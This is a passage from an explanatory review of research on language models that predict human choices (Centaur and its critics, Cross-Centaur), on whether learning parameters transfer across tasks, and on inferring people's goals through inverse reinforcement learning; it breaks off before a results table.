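People in choices13k make each choice five times. If Ana has picked B four times, a model given those choices can predict that she will pick B again without using what B pays. Several critics suspect that much of Centaur's accuracy comes from patterns like this.

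Xie and Zhu (2025) argue this in *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks*. (Zhu also led the study of matrix games.) For a slot-machine game with 30 options, they deleted the aim of the game, the explanation of the rewards and all the feedback, leaving only the available responses, a marker for each new round and the person's choices. For a task in which people base a judgement on several cues, they deleted the cues, leaving little more than a sequence of answers.

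Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, focused on the instructions. They deleted the instructions in one condition and in another replaced them with ones that contradicted the task, which should worsen the predictions of a model that relies on them. In a third condition they deleted everything except the choices. Each of the two studies covered four experiments. According to Oh and Gobet's summary of both studies, Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the critics removed the instructions or reduced the text to the choice history.

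Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a good average score doesn't show which information a model used. The model may use whichever pattern predicts best, even if the participants were responding to something else.

Namazova and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur as a synthetic participant, which meant it had to generate a whole session itself instead of predicting the next choice in a real person's session. They found that its behaviour diverged systematically from people's, even though its predictions were accurate. A model that mostly predicts repetition could do well at predicting the next choice but badly at generating a session, where it has no real choices to repeat.

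### Removing the task piece by piece

Oh and Gobet extended these tests to 32 experiments. They compared the full text with three reduced versions. They removed the instructions from the first. In the second, they also replaced the content of stimuli and feedback with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", but kept the layout and a minimal statement of which responses were allowed. The third kept only that statement and the person's choices.

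The table shows negative log-likelihoods for Centaur itself in six of the experiments. The last column gives the published scores of the specialised models.

| Experiment | Full text | No instructions | Content masked | Choices only | Random guessing | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition gambles | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| choices13k | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
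| Slot machine with 30 options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 2.76 |
| Judgement from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| Gardening decisions | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Options with several attributes | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

The critics are largely right about the competition gambles. When Centaur is given a person's earlier choices but no other information about the gambles, it keeps 82% of its advantage over random guessing, compared with half on choices13k.

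In each of the first four rows, Centaur with choices alone also beats, matches or comes very close to the specialised model, so its lead over specialised models is weak evidence that it has learned how people evaluate gambles. Some of those models are easy to beat. The one for choices13k is barely better than guessing, and the one for gardening decisions is worse.

In the last two rows, however, masking the content lowers Centaur's performance to the level of guessing or below, so here it must have been using what participants saw.

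To average across experiments, Oh and Gobet define information retention as

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced text}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{full text}}}$$

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for random guessing. A value of 1 means that nothing is lost, 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and a negative value means it does worse. They report averages for eight smaller models trained in the same way as Centaur, in the 27 experiments with a well-defined k. Retention was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with masked content and −0.26 with choices only.

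The total loss is therefore 1.26, and masking the stimuli and feedback accounts for 75.7% of it. In their abstract, Oh and Gobet describe this figure as the share of learned information that masking destroys, but it is a share of the total loss, which exceeds everything the models had learned. They conclude that neither the choice history nor the layout of the trials is enough to explain the models' performance.

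That conclusion holds for the average, but results varied a lot between experiments. With choices only, the eight models were still at or above the level of guessing in 20 of the 27 experiments, and a few experiments with very negative values pulled the mean below zero. Centaur's own median retention was about a half with masked content and about a quarter with choices only. In a typical experiment, choice history and layout support a good part of Centaur's accuracy, but what participants saw and were told also matters a lot.

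Scores worse than guessing also need careful interpretation, because missing information alone shouldn't make a model worse than a coin flip. In some tasks, each screen offers a different pair of options, and masking the stimuli hides which pair is available. With eight options in all, a model that spreads its probability evenly over them scores 2.08, while guessing between the two on the screen scores 0.69. In one learning task, masking worsened Centaur's score from 0.50 to 2.07, which fits this explanation.

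The placeholders may also distort the models' predictions. In four experiments, the models predicted better from a version with less text. Oh and Gobet think this could happen if a model treats "some points" as a real reward. Training a new model on masked text from the start would separate the value of the missing information from the errors caused by strange wording.

Oh and Gobet also tested whether the tuned models' predictions depended on the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, so the order of earlier sets shouldn't affect the next answer. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions. In another experiment, 1,295 people chose between sooner and later payments, with each offer depending on their previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that had learned the structure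 of both tasks would show this pattern. But there was only one experiment of each kind, and shuffling the offers also created sequences that the models had never seen in training. That unfamiliarity alone could have changed their predictions.

### Experiments outside the training data

Many of Centaur's creators went on to assemble a larger collection, Psych-201, described in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, about 3.5 times as many people as Psych-101. Researchers contributed their own datasets after a public call. The additions include price lists from the Basel–Berlin study and matrix games from Zhu and colleagues.

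Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test Centaur on tasks that weren't in its training data. Centaur predicted choices better than untuned Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The improvement is modest, but it would be hard to explain if Centaur had only memorised its training tasks. It is weaker evidence against the shortcut objection, because a tendency to predict repetition could also help in a new task.

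The paper's main result is that models tuned to follow instructions, to reason or to process images predicted people's responses slightly worse than the same models before that training, by an average of 0.11, 0.14 and 0.07 standard deviations respectively. Among Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Assistants are trained to answer correctly, which people often fail to do. So a chatbot may be a worse starting point for a model of human choice than the model it was built from, although further training can also make a model more human-like, as it did with Centaur.

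Binz and colleagues also gave the models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. A description of Ana is evidently much less useful to these models than a record of her last few choices.

### Fourteen smaller models

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. They focused on five Qwen and three Llama models, which differ in size but can all process long sessions. They tested these models on held-out participants in familiar experiments, and then on 18 new experiments from Psych-201, where the people, the items and the task all differed from those in training.

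| Negative log-likelihood | Held-out people, familiar experiments | New people, 18 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tuned models, best to worst | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Best untuned model (Qwen, 14 billion parameters) | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Tuned models that beat it | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The two columns cover different experiments, so scores can safely be compared only within a column. In the first column, model size makes little difference. Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet reran it, which is in the middle of the range. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match it if they allowed a larger trained addition. In the second column, the eight models' scores span a range almost nine times as wide as in the first.

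A test on held-out participants can't show which model will transfer to a new experiment. All eight models predicted the familiar experiments about equally well, perhaps close to the limit that people's inconsistency allows, but they differed in how well they predicted a new one.

The comparison with the best untuned model, however, mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of size, because most of the eleven tuned models that lost to it are much smaller. Each of the eight models did better on the new experiments than its own untuned version. The largest Qwen model went from 0.87 to 0.79 and the smallest Llama model from 1.15 to 1.03. The average improvement was about 0.10, compared with 0.19 on familiar experiments.

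Tuning didn't help in every experiment. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word that may spell out a different colour. After tuning, one small Qwen model got much worse at predicting their responses, going from 0.28 to 0.63.

Larger models also predicted better before tuning. A Qwen model with ten times the parameters of another led it by 0.062 on familiar experiments and 0.118 on new ones. After tuning, the lead was 0.014 on familiar experiments but still 0.104 on new ones. So tuning on Psych-101 closes most of the gap on familiar experiments but little of it on new ones, where what the larger model learned from ordinary text still seems to help.

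Most of the spread comes from one group of experiments. The next table covers the 15 new experiments with a fixed number of options, using the scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect prediction.

| Kind of new experiment | Eight tuned models, worst to best | Largest Qwen model, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices (2) | 27% to 37% | 29%, 37% |
| Multi-stage decisions (2) | 48% to 58% | 53%, 58% |
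| Slot machines and similar learning tasks (4) | 32% to 38% | 25%, 38% |
| Language, attention and arithmetic (7) | 14% to 49% | 41%, 49% |

Model size matters most for experiments on language, attention and arithmetic. The models differ much less on the other three kinds of experiment, which are well represented in Psych-101. For example, both multi-stage experiments are versions of the two-step task, which is in Psych-101. The "new" experiments therefore range from versions of familiar tasks to tasks that are not closely similar to anything in the training data.

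### Principles or a collection of tasks

Centaur learned something more general than a collection of separate tasks, and it carries over to new experiments. For the largest Qwen model, the gain from tuning was biggest in the slot-machine group, at 13 percentage points, as expected for new experiments that resemble old ones. But the gain was still 8 points in the language, attention and arithmetic group, where tuning should have done little if Centaur had learned only separate tasks.

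What the model learned from tuning may be general, but it need not be a principle of human decision-making. Before tuning, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 1.85 on a test of how people interpret language, where lower is better and guessing among the four options scores 1.39. A model can only do worse than guessing if it gives high probability to wrong answers or some probability to responses that aren't available. Tuning brought the score down to 1.07. Some of this improvement may come from learning which responses are possible and how unpredictable people are.

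Researchers could check this by adjusting the untuned model's confidence with one or two parameters, much as Thomas and colleagues did when they applied a network trained on students' choices to online workers. Any advantage the tuned model still had would be better evidence that it had learned how people choose.

Even then, accurate prediction would not be an explanation. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, Centaur's creators present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, reasoning that a model that reproduces behaviour so well may share something with the mechanisms of the mind. Oh and Gobet disagree, arguing that such models contain no account of how a person makes a choice.

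They propose a more modest use, as an estimate of the best score any model could reach in a familiar experiment. If a psychological theory falls far short of the estimate, it has missed a regularity in people's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues similarly used a neural network to measure how complete theories about games are. But the missing regularity may not be very interesting. On choices13k, part of the gap between Centaur and the specialised model comes from people's earlier choices, so a theory of how people value gambles could be correct and still fall short of the estimate.

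Oh and Gobet also find that more participants of the same kind would add little. They trained the largest Qwen model on increasing amounts of Psych-101, and doubling the data four times improved its score on familiar experiments by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Every training set included all 160 experiments, so these results don't show what a wider range of experiments would add. Training on 40, 80 and then 160 experiments, with the total number of choices held constant, would test that better. Each increase should improve predictions even for tasks unlike any in the training data if the models learn principles that many tasks share, but mainly for tasks similar to the added experiments if they learn tasks one by one.

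## Predicting one person's choices in a new task from an old one

To predict a person's choices in a new task, a modeller has to decide what to carry over from their record in the old one. The modeller could carry over a fitted parameter, but prospect theory's parameters did badly when researchers compared people's lottery choices with the same people's play in a card game. Psychologists also often treat the parameters of learning models as lasting traits. Newer methods train a neural network on people who did both tasks, so that it extracts whatever helps to predict one from the other, without the modeller choosing a parameter in advance.

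### The learning rate

In a reward-learning task, people choose between the same options many times and see after each choice whether it paid. The standard model keeps an estimate Q of each option's value and corrects it after each outcome r:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest outcome. (It is unrelated to the exponent α in prospect theory.) Suppose Ana thinks a box has a 50% chance of containing a coin, so Q is 0.5, and she finds one, so r is 1. With α = 0.2, her estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the box is empty next time, it falls to 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48. With α = 0.8, her estimate would rise to 0.9 and then fall to 0.18. A high learning rate helps when the world changes quickly, but it also makes her overreact to a bit of bad luck.

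The softmax rule then turns the estimates into choices, so a typical model has at least a learning rate and a β. Many researchers fit one learning rate for outcomes that are better than expected and another for outcomes that are worse. If the rate for good outcomes is higher, they say the person has a positivity bias. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a coin followed by an empty box moves Ana's estimate from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to 0.585. She ends up more optimistic than she began, although she had one good outcome and one bad one.

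### The same people in three learning tasks

If the learning rate is a personal trait, people should have similar rates in different tasks. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) reports on 291 people aged 8 to 30 who did three learning tasks in a single session. It compares parameters across tasks for the 247 who met the performance criteria in all three.

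In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct guess earned a reward 70% of the time and a wrong guess 30% of the time. In the box task, one of two boxes had a coin 75% of the time and the other never did. The boxes swapped roles without warning. In the key task, participants learned which of three keys went with each picture. The correct key always earned a point and the others never did.

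The researchers found the best model for each task and fitted it to each person. These are the average values:

| Parameter | Butterflies | Boxes | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | 0 (fixed by the model) | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Decision noise (1/β) | 0.095 | 0.33 | On a different scale |

The learning rates barely overlapped between tasks, so they depended more on the task than on the person. A modeller who used one task's rates in the other would make large errors. Suppose someone values a box at 0.75 just before the boxes swap roles. With the key task's rate of 0.03, ten empty boxes in a row would lower that value only to 0.55. With the box task's own rate of 0.62, two empty boxes would lower it to 0.11.

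Some of this difference comes from the models. The key-task model includes a working-memory component that can store an answer after a single trial, so its learning rate measures only the remaining, slower learning. The learning rate in the box-task model measures something broader.

People could still keep their rank even if the values change. Eckstein and colleagues predicted each person's parameter in one task from the same parameter in another, controlling for age. The coefficients are standardised, so they can be read much like correlations:

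| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and keys | Boxes and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Only the four coefficients for noise and reward learning that involve the butterfly task are statistically significant, and even the strongest of these is weak. The box and key tasks have the least in common, and no parameter in one significantly predicts the same parameter in the other.

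Noisy estimates could also produce low coefficients, so Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who each kept the same parameters in all three tasks, then fitted the same models to them. The estimates for every parameter agreed between tasks. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, real participants' estimates agreed significantly less than those of the simulated people, so estimation noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the simulated people behaved exactly as the models assume, which real people don't, so the simulation probably overstates how much agreement to expect from real people, even if their parameters stayed the same across tasks.

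The learning rate after no reward shows why a trait might not be the right thing to look for. In the key task, a missing reward always means that the answer was wrong, so reacting to it helps. In the box task, the correct box is empty a quarter of the time, so patience helps. Good performers had a higher rate than others in the key task and a lower one in the box task. The rate also rose with age in the key task, but fell to a minimum at about age 13 to 15 in the box task. Someone who adapts well to each task will have a different learning rate in each, and the ability to adapt may be what carries over.

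Decision noise may carry over simply because some people were tired or bored on the day of testing. The main pattern across 54 behavioural measures and parameters separated people who were accurate and engaged from people who were slow and missed trials. High noise went with poor performance in all three tasks. Everyone did the tasks in one visit, so a person's state that day could make them look noisy in all of them.

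### An unbiased learner who looks biased

A fitted parameter can also indicate a bias the person doesn't have. Godara (2025) shows this in *Bias or Optimality* with simulated learners who use Bayes' rule, the standard for combining evidence without bias.

Suppose Ana starts out believing that a slot machine's chance of paying could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. After s wins in n tries, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

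$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Her estimate is 1/2 before she plays, 2/3 after a win, and 1/2 again if she then loses. Godara rewrites this as a learning rule of the usual form and finds that the learning rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n+3}$$

The learning rate is the same for wins and losses, so there is no positivity bias. But it falls as evidence accumulates, from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/12 for the tenth, whereas the standard model assumes it stays constant.

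Godara simulated Bayesian learners who chose between two machines and saw the results of both, then fitted the standard model to their choices. The fitted learning rates were higher for good news than for bad news about the chosen machine, and lower for good news than for bad news about the other machine. Researchers who found this pattern in people would diagnose both positivity bias and confirmation bias (here, learning more from results that support one's choice), but the simulated learners had neither bias.

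This happens because Bayesian learners seldom switch machines. Early luck pushes their two estimates apart while the learning rate is still high. Later outcomes hardly move the estimates, so the learner tends to stay with the machine that is ahead. In a model with equal, constant rates, the estimates keep moving after every outcome, so the model predicts too much switching. If the rates are allowed to differ, the fitting procedure can correct this by raising the chosen machine's estimate a lot after a win and lowering it only a little after a loss, which keeps that machine ahead. The apparent bias makes up for the falling learning rate that the model leaves out. Godara notes that Katahira (2018) had already shown that a habit of repeating choices can create a similar apparent bias.

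This doesn't establish that people are unbiased. Godara also fitted the models to human choices from a 2017 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. The Bayesian model, which has one free parameter, had an average negative log-likelihood of 9.48, while a confirmation-bias model with three parameters fit better, at 6.89. He compared them on a criterion that doubles these figures and adds a penalty for each parameter, here about 3.2 points. The Bayesian model did slightly better on it, at 22.1 against 23.3, and was the best model for most participants.

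The result depends on the size of the penalty for each parameter. Under another common criterion, which has a penalty of 2 points per parameter, the confirmation-bias model would lead by 19.8 to 21.0. Godara suspects that a model with both a bias and a falling learning rate may describe people best, in which case the bias would be smaller than earlier studies suggested. He does not conclude that people are Bayesian.

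He proposes an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Suppose two machines both pay half the time, but the left one happens to pay more often early on. By the end, a Bayesian learner's estimate of the left machine's payout rate should be near 0.5, while a biased learner's might still be 0.7. Researchers could then teach people about a new machine that pays 60% of the time and let them choose between it and the left one. The Bayesian learner would tend to choose the new machine, and the biased learner the left one.

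The same mistake could make a stable person look inconsistent across tasks. The Bayesian learning rate averages 0.16 over the first ten outcomes and 0.06 over the first fifty. A researcher who fitted constant rates to a short task and a long one could conclude that Ana learns faster in the short task, although she follows the same rule in both.

### Turning a person's choices into a point

A neural network can avoid some of these problems because nobody has to specify in advance how people learn. *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* (Higashi, 2026) describes a method called EIDT, named after its four parts: an encoder, an individual latent representation, a decoder and a task solver.

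The encoder is a network that takes a person's choices in the old task and outputs a few numbers. In the main experiment there were two, so each person becomes a point on a plane. The decoder is another network, which turns that point into the weights of a third network, the task solver. The task solver predicts the person's choices in the new task. Higashi trains the encoder and decoder together on people who did both tasks, adjusting them to make the predictions match what those people chose. After that, a new person only has to do the old task for the model to predict their choices in the new one.

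The main test used two versions of a decision task, one with two choices per round and the other with three. For each choice, participants saw a picture of an animal and pressed one of two keys. The key took them to one of two further pictures, with probabilities of either 80% and 20% or 60% and 40%. At the end of the round, they either got a reward or didn't. Eighty-one people played 150 rounds of each version. Higashi trained the method on 80 of them, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every participant.

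He compared EIDT with a standard learning model whose parameters he fitted to the person's choices in one version of the task and reused in the other. EIDT predicted choices significantly better, both from two steps to three and from three to two.

But EIDT had an advantage in this comparison. It was trained on choices by 80 other people in the new version, while the learning model had only the person's own choices in the old one. Higashi had also found that a network that treats everyone alike predicted choices within a version better than a learning model with average parameters. EIDT might therefore have predicted better because it had a better model of people in general. The transfer test did not compare EIDT with a network trained on the average person in the new version, which would have measured how much knowing the individual helps.

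Higashi also used one person's point to predict another person's choices, and the predictions got worse the further apart the two points were. This is better evidence that the points describe individuals. He then had each personalised network play the new version of the task. How often a network picked the high-reward option in the last step correlated with how often its person did, at 0.84 going from the two-step version to the three-step version and 0.89 going the other way. Some of this agreement may arise because each network faced the same problems as its person, and some problems were easier than others.

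To see what the points represent, Higashi gave the encoder the choices of 1,000 simulated learners with known parameters. Each coordinate of a learner's point depended on both its learning rate and its β, so the map contains much of the information in these usual parameters.

EIDT also worked when 60 people identified digits in noisy images. The four conditions were easy or difficult and stressed either speed or accuracy. EIDT beat its comparison model in all 12 transfers between conditions, though that model had again been trained only on the old condition. EIDT also reproduced some individuals' quirks, such as one participant's trouble with 6 and 7.

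These transfers are all between versions of one task. Higashi acknowledges this and expects the method to fail when two tasks require completely different mental functions. Using EIDT to link Ana's gambling task to the airport route task would also require collecting data from people who had done both.

A statistical model can share information between less similar tasks if its designers specify which parameters should be related. *Shared Hidden-factor Information Framework for Multiple Behavioral Tasks* (Bian, Wang and Guo, 2026) combines a reward-learning task with one in which people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. People who responded slowly in one task also tended to respond slowly in the other, with correlations of 0.57 among participants with depression and 0.76 among healthy volunteers. The model gives each person hidden factors that affect, in both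 tasks, how much evidence they gather before responding and which response they lean towards at the start. In simulations, the model estimated people's parameters more accurately than fitting each task separately did. It does not share the learning rate between tasks, so it pools information about how people respond rather than how they learn from rewards.

### Twelve tasks and a language model

Asano and colleagues tested transfer between tasks that differ much more. They recruited Americans online and assigned each person two of four task categories. Each category has three tasks, so each participant did six, usually in a little over half an hour. The public dataset, Cross-Psych-101, has 261,551 decisions by 591 people, and the experiments also used data from ten others who later opted out of publication.

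| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Slot machines | Choosing among 2, 4 or 30 options and learning from the rewards |
| Trade-offs | Gambles, sooner or later payments, and a card game in which players stop or risk a loss |
| Structure | Sorting figures into groups, estimating a number from two cues, and picking the odd one out |
| Social | Contributing to a group project, allocating money between oneself and a stranger, and offering or accepting a split of 100 points |

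Cross-Centaur is a language model trained on these data. Its input is a description of an old task, a record of what a person did in it, and a description of a new task. Like the original Centaur, it predicts the person's choices in the new task one by one and can use their earlier choices in that task, so it doesn't rely on the old record alone.

Asano and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 to serve as the study's baseline. They call it Centaur, but the original Centaur is a different model with 70 billion parameters. They then trained the baseline further on their new data to produce Cross-Centaur.

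On participants left out of training, Cross-Centaur had a lower error than the baseline in all four task categories, even when the old task came from a different category than the new one. For trade-off tasks predicted from another category, the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.802 to 0.720. But the baseline had never trained on the new dataset, so this doesn't show that Cross-Centaur learned anything about individuals. It could have done better just by learning how people in general behave in these 12 tasks.

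### Swapping in another person's record

Asano and colleagues separated the two explanations by replacing the person's record in the old task with someone else's. If the model uses information about the individual, its predictions should get worse. The table gives the overall error with each record, then how much the error increased depending on where the replacement record came from.

| New task | Own record | Another person's record | Increase: record from the same task | Increase: another task in the category | Increase: a different category |
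|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Trade-offs | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Social | 1.065 | 1.119 | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

Averaged over three kinds of record, the person's own record appears to help a lot in trade-off and social tasks and very little in structure tasks. The largest increases come from records of the same task the model is predicting. When the record comes from a different category of task, it makes almost no difference whose it is, so nearly all of Cross-Centaur's advantage over the baseline there must come from having learned more about the tasks rather than about the person.

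Within the trade-off category, though, some information about individuals does carry over between tasks. The model gives a typical choice a probability of about 45% when it has the same person's record from an earlier task, compared with 42% when it has someone else's. The gain is modest, but the tasks are quite different, and correlations between behavioural measures of risk-taking are often close to zero.

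The trait that carries over may be how predictable a person is, rather than their attitude to risk. A model scores better if it captures this predictability, and decision noise was one of the few parameters that partly carried over in Eckstein and colleagues' study. In the card game, the model has to predict the number of the face-down card a person selects, so someone who always works from left to right is easy to predict, whether they are bold or cautious. This habit could explain part of the 0.130 increase for records from the same task.

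The swap may also exaggerate how useful the right record is, because the wrong one can mislead the model. If Ana is cautious and the record belongs to a gambler, the prediction could be worse than one based on the average person. Asano and colleagues also left out the old task altogether. In trade-off tasks this gave an error of 0.889, worse than using a stranger's record. But Cross-Centaur was always given a record during training, so it may have done poorly without one only because the input was unfamiliar. A model trained without records would be a fairer comparison.

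However, the average error may understate the old record's value. Once the model has a person's first 20 choices in the new task, the old record adds little. It should matter most for the earliest predictions, such as Ana's first choice of route when the modeller knows only about her gambles. Scoring only the first few choices in each new task would test this directly.

The researchers also looked for information about individuals inside the model. They trained small classifiers on its internal activity to judge whether a person would be above or below the median on some tendency in the new task, such as risk-taking. For trade-off tasks, the classifiers were right 75% of the time when the person's record came from the same category and 48%, no better than chance, when it came from another. With records from other categories, they were right 61% of the time for slot machines and 63% for structure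 tasks. Each category had only about 60 test participants, so luck alone could easily produce a figure in the high 50s, and these two results are weak evidence of transfer between categories.

### Tasks left out of training

In all of these tests, Cross-Centaur had trained on other people doing the new task. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, Asano and colleagues removed one task at a time from the training data, both as an old task and as a new one, then predicted people's choices in that task.

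Cross-Centaur beat the baseline in nine of the 12 tasks, but usually by a small margin. The average error fell from 1.016 to 1.010. The largest improvement was in splitting 100 points, where the error fell from 1.830 to 1.777. Predictions got worse in the other three tasks: gambles (0.505 to 0.520), picking the odd one out (0.814 to 0.821) and allocating money between oneself and a stranger (1.618 to 1.649).

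The result for gambles is the most relevant to Ana. When the training data left out the gambling task but still included two other trade-off tasks, learning from people who had done several tasks did not help the model predict choices between gambles. Asano and colleagues describe the gains on unfamiliar tasks as more modest. They ran the swap test only on tasks in the training data, so it isn't clear whether even these small gains come from information about the individual.

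Twelve tasks may be too few to learn what connects one task to another. When one is left out, the model has only 11 examples of how people's behaviour changes between tasks, and some of those are very similar. A wider range of tasks would probably help. Researchers would also have to test people on different days. Everyone in Cross-Psych-101 did the tasks in one short session, so a model's predictions could reflect how alert someone was during it rather than a lasting trait.

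## Inferring people's goals by learning how they plan

The models in the previous sections predict what people will do. A machine that helps Ana also has to infer what she wants, because she may be bad at getting it. If she often misses her flights, a good model will predict that she will miss the next one, but to help her catch it, the machine should tell her to leave earlier.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Engineers represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much the person wants it. They look for the reward function that best explains what the person did. This requires a model of the person's planner, the procedure that turns a goal and a situation into actions. Most methods assume the planner is optimal or makes softmax choices.

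*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example of how assuming the wrong bias can lead a machine to infer the wrong goal. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated how long the work would take. But a machine that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that they enjoy long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

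Softmax choice doesn't solve this problem. It treats mistakes as random, so the machine can't tell whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues therefore asked whether a machine could learn the planner from data instead of assuming one.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

In general, a person's goals can't be inferred from their behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. The person's policy π lists what they do in every situation. Together, p and R explain the person's behaviour if the planner produces that policy when given the reward function, so that p(R) = π.

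For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. For example, a planner p that ignores its goal and always outputs π gives p(R) = π for every R. More observations of behavior don't help identify the reward function, because this result holds even when the whole policy is known.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out that absurd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's. Pairing the absurd planner with a reward of zero everywhere adds only a few lines to the policy's program. Describing a person whose only goal is to do exactly what they are already doing also adds only a few lines, so both explanations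 are among the shortest available.

A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the absurd ones, though they don't prove it. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is short.

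Simplicity also fails to separate a goal from its opposite. Take Ana's earlier choice between a sure $10 and a long shot she values at $13. With β = 0.5 per dollar, she picks the long shot 82% of the time. Now suppose she hates money, so that each dollar is worth −1 to her, and β is −0.5, so that she tends to pick whatever she wants least. The two minus signs cancel:

$$e^{0.5 \times 13} = e^{(-0.5) \times (-13)}$$

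She again takes the long shot 82% of the time. Both explanations are about equally simple and predict the same choices in every gamble, so no test on held-out data can tell them apart. But a machine that acted on the second explanation would try to make her lose money.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about goals or planners that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Psychologists can study these judgements directly. In an experiment in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants see an arrangement of blocks and one action someone takes on it, then rate which of two final arrangements that person was aiming for.

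### Two algorithms and the assumptions behind them

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This isn't enough to infer the person's goals, because someone who consistently pursues the opposite of their goal would fit this assumption too. So they also assume either that the person's planning is close to optimal or that the machine is given the person's goals in some of the environments.

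Shah and colleagues use grids of squares, some of which carry a reward or a penalty. The person walks around the grid to collect as much reward as possible. Shah and colleagues call each grid a task, but all the grids have the same rules, so they are more like items within one task.

An optimal planner for such a grid works out the value Q of taking action a in square s from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

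Here r is the immediate reward, T is the probability of ending up in square s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Repeating the calculation spreads information about each reward to squares further away. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network with an approximate version of this calculation built in. The network learns the numbers in this calculation from data, so it can represent someone who, for example, underestimates the risk of slipping.

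The researchers can adjust either the network or the rewards to make the predicted actions match the observed ones. Algorithm 1 is for cases where they know some of the rewards:

1. Train the network on grids with known rewards until it reproduces the person's actions.
2. Keep the network fixed. For each remaining grid, guess the rewards and adjust the guess until the network's output matches what the person did.

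Algorithm 2 works without known rewards and relies on the person being close to optimal:

1. Simulate optimal agents and train the network to imitate them.
2. Use this network to make a first guess at the rewards behind the person's actions.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until the predicted actions match the person's.

### Simulated people in a grid

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people with known biases. Each simulated person moved through a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. On each turn, they could go in one of four directions or stay put, and a move could fail and send them sideways.

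The researchers simulated six people, plus a noisy version of each that made softmax choices, for 12 in all. One of the six was optimal, and one was short-sighted, noticing only nearby rewards. Another was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and a fourth was underconfident. The last two overvalued immediate rewards. The naive one set out for a large reward but gave in to a small one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.

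Each run used 8,000 demonstrations. For Algorithm 1, the rewards were known in 7,000 of these, and the algorithm had to infer them in the other 1,000. Each demonstration was a complete policy, with a choice for every open square in a grid. At least half of the squares were open, so 8,000 demonstrations contain at least 784,000 choices, compared with 200 in Ana's record. Shah and colleagues say that the algorithms could easily be adapted to use single routes instead.

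They scored each inferred goal by planning optimally for it and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table averages these scores over the simulated people.

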